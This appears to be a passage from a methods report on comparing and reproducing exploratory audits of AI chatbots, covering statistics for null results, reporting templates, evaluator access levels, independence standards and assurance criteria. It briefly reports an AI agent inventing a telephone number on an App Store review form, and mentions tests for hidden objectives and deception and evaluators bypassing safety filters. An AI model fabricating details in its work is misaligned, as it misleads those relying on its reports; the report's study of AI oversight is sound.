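Team B asked about savings once and passed the answer. Even if the answer had been good, it would have established little, as the first row shows. A reader needs the number of questions on each topic to know whether "reliable on the rules" means a 5% limit or a 95% one.

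These limits also assume that the questions are a random sample of what claimants ask. Kaur points out that without some assumption connecting the test to real use, a clean test puts no limit on harm in real use. Similar questions also weaken the evidence. If 60 questions consist of six groups of ten variations, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides 60 by 1 + 9 × 0.1, making the 60 answers worth about 32 independent ones.

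Exploratory testing departs much further from these assumptions, because each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Kaur counts a whole exploratory campaign as one trial, even if the tester asks 100 follow-up questions. A second independent trial means starting again with no shared knowledge and a different tester, or a new random seed if the tester is a program. Entering Team B's total number of questions in the table would greatly overstate the team's evidence.

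A single campaign can still be informative if it distinguishes well between systems that have a fault and systems that don't. Suppose a search reports a certain fault in 90% of systems that have it and 10% of those that don't. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the fault is present fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9. If the search instead reports the fault in 85% of systems that don't have it, finding nothing reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high detection rate alone therefore doesn't make a search trustworthy.

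To measure these rates, auditors need a positive control, a system that they know has the fault, such as the secretly altered chatbot suggested earlier. The agency could ask for ten copies of a chatbot that misstate the deadline for appeals and ten that state it correctly, then have Team B's testers spend a session on each without knowing which is which. If they report the fault in six of the altered copies and one of the correct ones, a later session in which they find nothing would divide the odds of the fault by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. If the odds were even before that session, the chance that the fault is there would fall to 31%. The exercise would use 20 sessions, half of what two testers can complete in two weeks, and the rates would be rough with only ten copies of each kind. It is probably worth doing only for a fault that would rule out a purchase.

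Kaur's argument that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure could mislead a buyer. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts to compare harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, at which a tester would expect about five and three failures respectively. One failure, like none, therefore favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges, so the example compares two reassuring results. It gives a buyer no reason to ignore a failure that testers can reproduce.

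### What two exploratory audits can compare

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always judge outputs in the same way, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts based on what they want to learn. Exploratory auditors can follow this by sharing their criteria for judging outputs and leaving each team free to search in its own way.

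Individual findings are the easiest to compare. Anyone can ask the rival chatbot Team A's savings question. If the first chatbot misleads in 16 of 20 new conversations and the rival in three of 20, the rival is better on that question. But because Team A found the question by looking for the first chatbot's weaknesses, the result doesn't show which chatbot is better in general. The teams should also test Team B's findings about the rival on the first chatbot.

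**Severity** ratings are comparable if both teams use the same scale and define its levels by consequences. Level 1 might be an inconvenience, level 2 a delayed payment, level 3 the loss of part of a benefit and level 4 the loss of all of it. The scale also has to specify whether graders should consider the typical outcome or the worst plausible one. An invented telephone number typically wastes ten minutes, but someone with a deadline that day could lose a month's benefit. The teams can pool their findings, remove the chatbots' names and have people from both teams grade every finding. They should record frequency separately, so that a rare disaster and a common nuisance don't both get rated "medium".

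For **coverage**, the teams need a shared list of topics and a record of how many sessions each team spent on each topic. The agency can then limit its comparison to topics both teams tested.

**Effort** includes the number of sessions, the time spent testing rather than investigating bugs, and the testers' experience. It helps explain how many problems a team found, but dividing that count by the number of sessions doesn't give a fair score, because testers usually find the obvious problems first. If Team A found 12 problems in 40 sessions and Team B found six in 20, both found 0.3 per session, but Team A might have found nine in its first 20. That count could be checked in the session sheets, though it would also depend on the order in which Team A covered its topics.

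**A shared core of scripted tests** gives the agency its best overall comparison. Suppose the agency also gives the rival chatbot Team A's 150 helpline questions, and the same two graders mark both sets of answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The first chatbot fails 51 questions (34%) and the rival fails 33 (22%).

The intervals around these two rates overlap, running from about 26% to 42% and from 15% to 29%. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, 2026 guidance from a Canadian government department, sensibly warns that when intervals overlap there may be no statistical reason to rank one model above another. But here both chatbots answered the same questions, so the agency can compare them question by question. If the first chatbot alone failed 30 questions and the rival alone failed 12, the difference is 18 out of 150, or 12 percentage points, with an interval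 from about 4 to 20 points, so the rival does seem better on this sample.

The agency should keep the core questions private, or a company could adjust its chatbot to answer them. It should also keep the core small, because if the scripted tests used up most of the two weeks, neither team would have time to find a fault like the savings answer.

The agency's comparison of the two chatbots could then look like this:

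| Evidence | First chatbot (Team A) | Rival (Team B) | What the agency can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 12 | 6 | Nothing about which is safer |
| Effort | 40 sessions | 20 sessions | The rival had a shorter examination |
| Sessions on savings | 14 | 2 | Problems with savings advice could easily be missing from B's report |
| Sessions on missed payments | 0 | 8 | No comparison on this topic |
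| Savings question, 20 conversations each | 16 misleading | 3 misleading | The rival is better on this question |
| Most severe finding | Level 4 | Level 4 | Either could cost someone a whole benefit |
| Shared core | 51 of 150 fail | 33 of 150 fail | The rival probably fails fewer helpline questions |

The raw counts are useless partly because a team can report one cause as one problem or as several. Overall grades have the same weakness, and they also depend on how each team weighs different kinds of fault. Two teams could agree on every finding in the table and still give the rival different grades, a B and a D, because one team cares most about the failure rate and the other about the most severe finding.

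### Open-world evaluations

Researchers who test what AI agents can do face the same problem. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. The researchers run only a few such tests, may help the agent past irrelevant obstacles, and read its logs closely instead of relying on a score.

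In one test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with five human interventions. Four were needed because of Apple's rules or a software crash. Only one was due to a limitation of the agent, which had lost track of where to find some login details. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a telephone number for Apple's review form. A pass-or-fail result would not have included this, because Apple approved the app anyway.

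Kapoor and colleagues concede that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. They accept this as the price of realism. Instead of trying to standardise the tasks, they propose six practices:

- State what capability the test measures and what a success would prove.
- Record when, why and how people intervened.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
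- Monitor the agent while it works.
- Do a trial run first.
- Report the cost.

Most of this also applies to exploratory audits. Interventions matter when testing a chatbot, since a tester who asks "are you sure?" may prompt a correction that an ordinary claimant would never get. Kapoor and colleagues write that publishing logs makes a test "replicable" because outsiders can verify its analysis. In this report's terms, the test is reproducible, since the outsiders don't gather new evidence.

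Cost is a less reliable guide to effort than the list suggests. The app test cost about $1,000, of which about $975 paid for checking whether Apple had finished its review and only $25 for building and submitting the app. Another team could have tested the agent just as thoroughly for a fraction of the total. A cost figure therefore needs a breakdown, much as a session sheet separates testing from setup. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting success relative to effort where possible, such as successes per dollar, because one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go.

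### What the reporting formats ask for

Several organisations have proposed what evaluators should report. *Audit Cards*, the broadest proposal, covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also requires auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports did fairly well on what they evaluated (1.25 on average) and how (1.15). They did badly on access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process, such as how the auditors were selected and paid (0.15). None gave conditions under which its results would go out of date. Only two of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks called for details of access and resources.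 These omissions are serious when comparing audits, because differences in access, time or payment could explain a difference in results.

The US standards agency's January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, is narrower. It covers only automated benchmarks, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* that, under the draft, evaluators should document what they want to measure, whether each benchmark measures it directly, and how they ran the test. They should also report the uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark. According to the draft, benchmarks work less well for subjective or changing tasks, which make up much of Team A's work.

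The international network built on that draft. According to UK AISI, agreeing on good practice should make evaluations easier to compare. The network's guidance advises evaluators to record each revision and label each log by purpose, so that nobody mistakes a trial run for a final result. The network also advises them to divide the test items into separate sets for exploring, tuning and final evaluation.

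The network's guidance excludes red teaming, tests of agents and open-world evaluations. Its suggested exploratory set contains only two to five items, whereas exploration takes up most of Team A's audit. Strictly speaking, the guidance doesn't cover Team A's confirmatory phase either, because people graded the answers.

ISED's guidance, which isn't limited to automated tests, recommends reporting the purpose, method, system version and settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also covers what to withhold. The public might get a general description of an attack, a trusted government body the details under suitable controls, and the developer whatever it needs to fix the fault.

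No single format suits Teams A and B, but they could combine the most useful fields.

| Field | Where to find it | What Team A might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | All four | Could the advice cause people to lose or miss out on benefits? |
| Version and settings | ISED, international network | Exploration on the public website; version not visible |
| Auditors and funding | *Audit Cards* | Includes a former caseworker; the state agency paid |
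| Access and resources | *Audit Cards* | No access to the system prompt; two weeks, 40 sessions |
| Changes to the method | International network | Version 2 raised failures in the first 100 transcripts from 20 to 33 |
| Uncertainty | NIST, ISED, international network | 51 of 150 failed; interval 26% to 42% |
| Expiry | *Audit Cards* | Retest after any model update or change in benefit rules |
| Information withheld | ISED | Core questions; the agency has a copy |

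For null results, Team A should add two more fields, following Kaur: what it counts as one trial, and whether it tested its search on a positive control. Kaur shows why the definition of a trial matters with Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, which states that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

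### Reports that are complete but empty

A team can fill in every field of a template and still tell the reader almost nothing. For example, "Limitations: results may not generalise" would be true of any audit. *Audit Cards* scored reports only on what they disclosed, so a team could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed its report and explaining why. That was a fair way to study disclosure, but a buyer would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of quality.

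Templates can also distract auditors from the purpose of the work. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes a NIST draft on evaluation that cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target. The publication advises organisations to ask whether they learned what they needed to know from an evaluation, not only whether the system passed. ISED also warns that rigid formats could encourage gaming, and wants templates to stay flexible.

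Long templates probably make this worse. Kaur's "minimum" template for a null result has 22 fields, which auditors must complete for every category of harm. Kaur maintains that laboratories already have the necessary data, but one field is how often a search flags a problem in a system that has none, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate. A small audit team would be tempted to enter a guess, which would then look like a measurement. *Audit Cards* also acknowledges that thorough reporting takes time away from auditing, especially in small organisations.

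The case for templates is still strong, because reports without them leave out so much. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST reports that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standard formats to save writers and readers time and effort. Readers who compare audits should benefit most, since they can look for the same information in the same place. A template also makes omissions easier to see. If the section headed "Access and resources" is blank, the agency knows what to ask about, whereas it might not notice that a 60-page report lacked a paragraph on access.

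It helps to ask for entries that could be proved false. An entry such as "Savings, 14 sessions; missed payments, none" is easy to check against the session sheets and helps the agency choose which topic to test next, whereas "We tested a wide range of topics" is too vague to check. The agency could pick three entries at random from each report and ask for the records behind them. This would make careless or invented entries riskier, but it wouldn't catch a team that had honestly recorded a poor search. The template should also leave space for anything its designers didn't anticipate, since Team A's most important finding didn't fit its starting criteria.

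## Access to the system and to the evidence

Because the state agency paid for the audit, it can ask Team A for the records behind the report. Others who doubt the report may get nothing. Suppose the agency rejects the first chatbot because it failed 34% of helpline questions, the company disputes the figure, and six months later a state legislator asks a new group, Team C, to check it. Team C needs access to the chatbot that Team A tested. It also needs information about that chatbot, such as the system prompt, the training data and the company's own test results, as well as Team A's records, including the transcripts, session sheets and codebook. It could easily get one of these without the others.

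### What Team C can't check

If the company has withdrawn the version that Team A tested but Team A's file is open, Team C can regrade the 150 answers to find out whether the audit is reproducible. But it can't ask that version new questions, so it can't find out whether a fault depended on one odd phrasing.

Now suppose the old version still runs, but Team A's contract forbids it to disclose the transcripts. Team C draws its own 150 helpline questions and fails 30 of the answers (20%). The gap of 14 percentage points between the teams is too wide to be explained by which questions each happened to draw. Team A may have graded more harshly, or the company may have rewritten the system prompt since. Regrading a few dozen of Team A's answers would probably show which explanation is right, but Team C can't see them.

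Without information from the company, Team C could use the chatbot and the transcripts to confirm the fault but not to explain it. The company can fix the fault in minutes if the system prompt tells the chatbot to quote only federal rules, but the repair could take much longer if the fault comes from training.

Team A also has good reason to withhold some records even when its contract allows it to share them. Helpline questions contain claimants' personal details, and a transcript that explains how to forge a payslip would help fraudsters. Tests of the most advanced models can produce worse, such as hazardous information about specific pathogens.

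### How deep access can go

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort out what a developer can give an outside evaluator. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. For the model itself they describe three depths:

- **Black-box access:** the evaluator asks questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This can include versions that the public never sees, such as one without safety training.
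- **Grey-box access:** the evaluator also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and can train it further on chosen examples.
- **White-box access:** the evaluator sees all of the model's internal activity and can alter it.

An extra layer of access, such as seeing the model's word probabilities, can spare an auditor many repeated questions. Suppose a chatbot must answer yes or no when asked whether somebody with $10,000 can qualify for SNAP, and it answers no 80% of the time. Asking 100 times gives an estimate with a margin of about eight percentage points either way, but an auditor who can see the probabilities can read off the 80% after asking once. The probabilities are less useful for Team A's real problem, because no single word decides whether a paragraph misleads a claimant. Sharing them also carries a risk for the company, because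 outsiders can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

Deep access matters most for claims that a fault is absent. Team A needed only the public website to prove that the chatbot can mislead savers. An auditor arguing that a model has no hidden objective would want far more access. In the auditing game described earlier, the only team that failed was the one without the weights or training data.

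But deep access can make a finding harder to repeat. Anyone can try Team A's savings question on the website, at least until the company updates the chatbot. To repeat a finding from the model's internal activity, a team needs the company to give it the same level of access.

### What the EU Code calls "appropriate"

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

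| | AL1: "best practice" | AL2: "the state of the art" | AL3: "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box | Adds further training, sampling controls and word probabilities | Adds full internal activity |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, outline of internal test results | Adds settings and a detailed account of test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
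| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The mapping is partly inferred. For example, the Code requires signatories monitoring a released model to give evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should also get such versions before release, since the risks are likely similar. They acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently.

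They are also inconsistent about time. They say AL1 evaluators have too little time to rerun tests or design their own, yet AL1 has the same 20-day minimum as AL2, and elsewhere they argue that 20 days makes such work possible. In practice, evaluators have had less time than any of the levels requires. Two outside groups had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

For Team C, the main omission is that no level includes continued access to a model after the company replaces it. Charnock and colleagues themselves argue that independent replication needs this access, because otherwise a developer could select its best runs and nobody could repeat them.

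Regulators may get more access than evaluators. In a response to draft EU rules, the Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2026) welcomed wording that would let the European Commission use model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer's employees have. FLI argues that testing through an API can't identify some systemic risks. These powers could let the Commission check an audit itself, but they wouldn't give Team C access.

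### The dispute over timing, scope and publication

Evaluators object to how much control developers have over evaluations. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that bringing in outsiders only partly solves this if the company chooses them, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

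Evaluators also argue that shallow access makes them miss risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with a week or two can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses but can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. Too little access can also produce false alarms, because evaluators don't have time to check whether an alarming result came from a faulty test.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents developers' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). According to the report, members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This aim is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge which times and depths those are.

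The Forum sees value in replication testing, in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests. It recommends focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as when a model narrowly avoids being classed as dangerous. But it warns that replication may need a nearly identical model and complete documentation, down to the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that assessors often can't get these. Some test techniques also expose trade secrets or rely on equipment that the developer can't share safely.

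These worries are legitimate. An evaluator who learns how to get past a model's safety filters could leak the method or misuse it, and one who works for several developers could reveal one company's secrets to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, confidentiality agreements and rooms where visitors read documents on site. They think these measures would probably work for AI too. That seems reasonable for documents, though their evidence comes mainly from other industries. They also note that some technical tools for private access are still slow or awkward to use.

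Security is a good reason to restrict who gets access and what information they can take away, but not to let the developer choose the week of the test or veto an unflattering conclusion. Developers have a better argument about timing, because models change before release. An evaluator who starts 20 business days before release may test a different version from the one the public gets, while one who starts later has less time.

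The confidentiality agreement that persuades a company to let Team A see the system prompt may also prevent Team A from showing it to Team C. Deeper access for Team A can therefore mean that Team C is able to check less of Team A's evidence.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

A standard could settle some of these terms before an audit starts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published one, AEF-1, in December 2025. The laboratory Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the network. SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard.

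AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that evaluators see system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant. How much access is sufficient depends on the claim. Team A's access to the public website was enough to measure what claimants would read, but not to explain it. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters and states in its public report when its access was too limited to assess something.

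The independence clause, section 2.2, reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this clause alone wouldn't stop a competitor of the provider from controlling the evaluator. For example, OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't forbid it. Nothing in the public announcements indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

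Section 2.4 covers other conflicts of interest. Its checklist has a question on whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who recently left the company or hope to join it. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company but the answer to the checklist question was "No". That answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures. The section also has a general clause on disclosing relevant conflicts, which should cover such cases, but it depends on the evaluator recognising a conflict, so a specific question would be harder to overlook.

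SecureBio accepts money to cover its costs in some engagements with companies and none in others, and discloses which. It never lets payment depend on the result. Team A meets this condition if the agency pays it the same fee whatever it finds. Team A would find it harder to reassure a reader who worries that the prospect of another contract influenced its findings. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure to secure future access, since an evaluator who wants the developer to invite it back has a motive to be lenient. Nearly every evaluator that relies on a company's permission has this motive, so disclosing it gives a reader little information.

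AEF-1's publication terms bear most directly on reproducibility. SecureBio controls its own analysis and wording. A developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but has no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Readers still have to take SecureBio's word for what the removed material contained.

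SecureBio also keeps some test questions private and gives companies only summary statistics. This protects future tests, but outsiders can't regrade the answers without seeing the questions. The agency would face the same trade-off with its private core of questions.

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that many of the Forum's twelve members have ties to AI companies through staff and donors. Those ties are a reason to want someone other than members to check whether members comply with the Forum's clauses, though they don't make the clauses wrong.

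### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies backed a different arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as the company's highly privileged staff. It goes further than AEF-1's independence clause by ruling out other significant commercial business between evaluator and company. It would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and public safety. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after unflattering findings.

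Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic argues that it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about it.

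A week later, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) raised "inconvenient questions" about whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. According to the announcement, METR will publish its own results, which addresses one obvious worry. But Anthropic chose to grant the access and could presumably withdraw it.

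Funding raises a similar doubt. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, supports embedding evaluators but warns that this may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

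Embedding evaluators should improve the first audit, but it does less to help a second team check it, because an outsider who reads METR's report still can't open the files behind it. As a partial remedy, the Forum's letter proposes embedding several organisations and letting them publish where they disagree. If two evaluators with different funders read the same internal records and reach the same conclusion, the audit has passed a real test of reproducibility, although everyone else has to trust that the test took place as described.

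### When a company shuts outsiders out

Companies have withdrawn researchers' access before. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the advertisements they saw and details of how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook called this unauthorised data collection and cited its privacy obligations under a US Federal Trade Commission order. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the Commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook that the order didn't stop it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

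Facebook had a legitimate interest in stopping outsiders from gathering its users' data, particularly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But it was also deciding whether research on itself could continue, and it cut off the researchers' access to its tools for studying public pages and advertisements. A chatbot company could do the same to Team B by closing its testers' accounts if they broke its terms of use, perhaps by posing as claimants.

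At the workshop Stanford HAI described, participants called for legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action if they follow stated rules. Such rules might require Team B to avoid using real claimants' data, report serious faults to the company first and avoid damaging the service. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't have let the New York researchers keep their accounts, so a safe harbour should also limit a company's power to suspend auditors' accounts.

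### Which remedies restore the check

The company could keep a snapshot of the version that Team A tested and let Team C question it. Team C could then look for the savings fault again on the same system, which would test replication rather than reproducibility. The snapshot has to include the system prompt, the sampling settings and any documents the chatbot looks up. If the chatbot searches the web, it will find newer pages than it did when Team A tested it.

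Team C would need some assurance that it has the right snapshot. On the first day of the audit, the company could give the agency a hash of the files, the kind of short code described earlier for locking criteria. A matching hash six months later would show that nobody had altered the files since, but it wouldn't prove that the public website was running them when Team A used it. Team A could reduce that doubt by putting 20 of its questions to both the website and the snapshot in the same week, although this would reveal only large differences.

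Team A could deposit its transcripts, session sheets and codebook with a university archive on the day it finishes. If Team C can read them, this restores reproducibility even after the company has withdrawn the chatbot. The deposit also prevents Team A from changing its records after somebody objects, but it can't show that the records were complete when they were deposited.

Developers' own archives don't fill this gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the EU Code must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, but Team C has no general right to read them.

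If only the archive's staff can open a sealed file, Team C can't check the figures itself. It has to trust the staff's certification that they are correct instead of trusting Team A. This may still be an improvement, since the archive has no stake in the result.

Team A can also publish most of the file, so that readers have to take less on trust. Suppose it withholds six of the 150 graded answers because they contain personal details. Readers regrade the other 144 and agree that 48 fail. The failure rate for all 150 must then be between 32% (48 out of 150), if none of the six failed, and 36% (54 out of 150), if all of them did. Readers can conclude that the chatbot fails about a third of the questions without trusting Team A about the missing answers. If the team withholds many answers, the range becomes too wide to be useful. For example, if it published only 90 answers, of which 30 failed,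 the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

**Secure inspection rooms.** If the transcripts should not be copied, Team C could read them in a supervised room. At three minutes each, one grader could grade all 150 in seven and a half hours. Team C would need to be free to take its grades and reasons out of the room. Otherwise, the company could allow the inspection but block the conclusion. The people admitted could then reproduce the grading, but the public would still rely on their account, so it would help to admit one grader nominated by the company and another by the charity. If both counted about 51 failures, readers would have less reason to suspect either.

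**Legal protection.** A safe harbour lets Team C test the current chatbot and publish its findings without asking the company for a favour or having to trust Team A. This makes it the best protection for replication on the current version, but it doesn't give Team C access to the old version or the old transcripts.

| Remedy | What Team C can check for itself | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
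| Preserved snapshot | Whether the old version has the fault | That Team A tested this version |
| Deposited records that Team C can read | Team A's grades and reasoning | That Team A deposited everything |
| Sealed records that only the archive can read | Nothing | The archive's certificate |
| Inspection room | Team A's grades and reasoning, on site | That the room holds the full file |
| Legal protection | Whether the current version has the fault | That the current version resembles the old one, if it wants to judge Team A's result |
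| Embedded evaluator's report | Whether the published reasoning holds together | The unpublished evidence |

It is best to arrange this before the audit starts, while the company still wants the agency's business. As a condition of bidding, the agency could require the company to keep the tested version for a year and let a second auditor use it. It could also require in Team A's contract that the records go to an archive. The charity lacks this leverage because it isn't buying anything. Team B can deposit its own transcripts, but it cannot make the company preserve the chatbot that produced them.

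## Whether an exploratory audit can support certification

Suppose the first company repairs its chatbot after reading Team A's report and wants to sell it to other states. The company asks Team A to examine the new version and certify that it gives safe advice on benefits. Officials in those states didn't hire Team A and can't see its file, and some will read only the certificate.

These officials want assurance, the accountants' term for an independent practitioner's stated conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, that something meets given criteria. A certificate gives that conclusion in short form. There is a simple argument that an exploratory audit can never support one:

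1. A certificate states that a system meets certain criteria.
2. Auditors must fix those criteria before they judge the evidence.
3. Exploratory auditors change their criteria in response to the evidence.
4. Therefore, an exploratory audit cannot support a certificate.

The first premise is close to a definition, although somebody could certify the auditors instead of the system. It already rules out the certificate the company requested, because an official can't tell from "gives safe advice" what would count as unsafe.

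The second premise is ambiguous about which evidence auditors must not see before fixing the criteria. Auditors who set the pass mark after seeing the results can pass anything, so they should fix the criteria before judging the evidence behind the conclusion. They can still use other evidence to write the criteria. Team A read 100 transcripts to write a rule, and doing so doesn't bias its count on 150 others.

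The third premise is true of Team A's audit as a whole but not of its confirmatory phase, because the team froze version 2 before that phase began. The argument holds only if the second and third premises are about the same evidence, and in a staged audit they aren't. It therefore shows that Team A can't base a certificate on the 200 transcripts from its exploration, but doesn't rule out a certificate based on the fresh answers.

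### Five tests for a criterion

A criterion can be unsuitable even if it is frozen. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. It requires a practitioner to decide before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable, which means they must have five characteristics. Under version 2 of Team A's criterion, an answer fails if it is false or if following it would make somebody lose a benefit. This version does fairly well on the five characteristics.

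| Characteristic | What it requires | Does version 2 have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users decide | Yes; officials want to know whether claimants will lose money |
| Completeness | It omits nothing likely to affect their decisions | Doubtful; it ignores advice that only delays a claim |
| Reliability | Different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results | Mostly; the two graders ended up disputing six answers out of 150 |
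| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Probably; the question arose before anyone knew the effect on the failure rate |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | Yes, if the certificate includes examples |

ICAEW describes the reliability test as consistency among "similarly qualified practitioners", so a disagreement between two caseworkers would count against version 2, but one between a caseworker and a software tester might not.

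The IAASB rejects vague expectations and judgements of an individual's experiences as criteria. The tester's unease about the savings answers could not have served as a criterion, but the team turned it into a rule that others could apply. Practitioners may write criteria for a particular job, as long as the result won't mislead the intended users. The IAASB considers it desirable for those users, or whoever commissioned the work, to acknowledge that such criteria suit their purposes. Team A should therefore ask the agency to accept version 2 in writing. Officials elsewhere had no say in the criterion, so the certificate should include a warning that Team A designed it for one agency.

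### When the criterion turns out to be wrong

If Team A had accepted an assurance engagement under version 1, which covers only false statements, the savings answers would have shown that that version's criterion was incomplete. A practitioner who discovers this midway must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified conclusion (favourable "except for" something), an adverse conclusion, or no conclusion.

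The parties can agree to change the terms of the work if they have a reasonable justification, but the practitioner may not disregard evidence from before the change. Signing two contracts would be simpler for Team A. It could explore under the first without promising a conclusion, and accept the assurance work only once the agency had approved version 2.

The IAASB gives practitioners much more freedom over their tests than over their criteria. In the more demanding kind of assurance work, practitioners who find evidence inconsistent with their original view of where errors are likely must revise that view and change the planned tests. Choosing each test based on the results of the last, as exploratory auditors do, is therefore compatible with assurance.

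Exploration can also justify withholding a certificate, even though it could not have justified granting one. Suppose the repaired chatbot does well under version 2, but a tester exploring it finds that it still tells people to phone an office before applying. The confirmatory phase alone might have missed this. If the resulting delays would matter to officials, version 2 is no longer complete enough, and a favourable certificate could mislead them.

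### How sure the auditor has to be

Practitioners can give two levels of assurance. For **reasonable assurance**, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and state positively that the system meets the criteria. For **limited assurance**, they do less work, accept more risk and state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the system doesn't meet the criteria. Their report must explain that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The IAASB doesn't assign a percentage to either level.

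A positive conclusion needs a threshold. Suppose the agency decides in advance that the chatbot may fail at most 10% of helpline questions under version 2. Team A asks the repaired chatbot 150 fresh questions, and six answers fail (4%). If the true failure rate were 10%, six or fewer failures would occur less than 1% of the time. If the graders are sound and the team tested the version on sale, this result is decent support for a positive conclusion about helpline questions.

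An exploratory audit can't avoid the rules on criteria by aiming for limited assurance, even though "we searched and found nothing" seems to fit that kind of conclusion. The rules apply to both limited and reasonable assurance. The practitioner must also expect to give users meaningfully more confidence than they had before, and Kaur's calculations showed that a search that finds nothing may provide very little confidence. A practitioner who lacks the evidence for reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance for that reason.

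### Findings without an opinion

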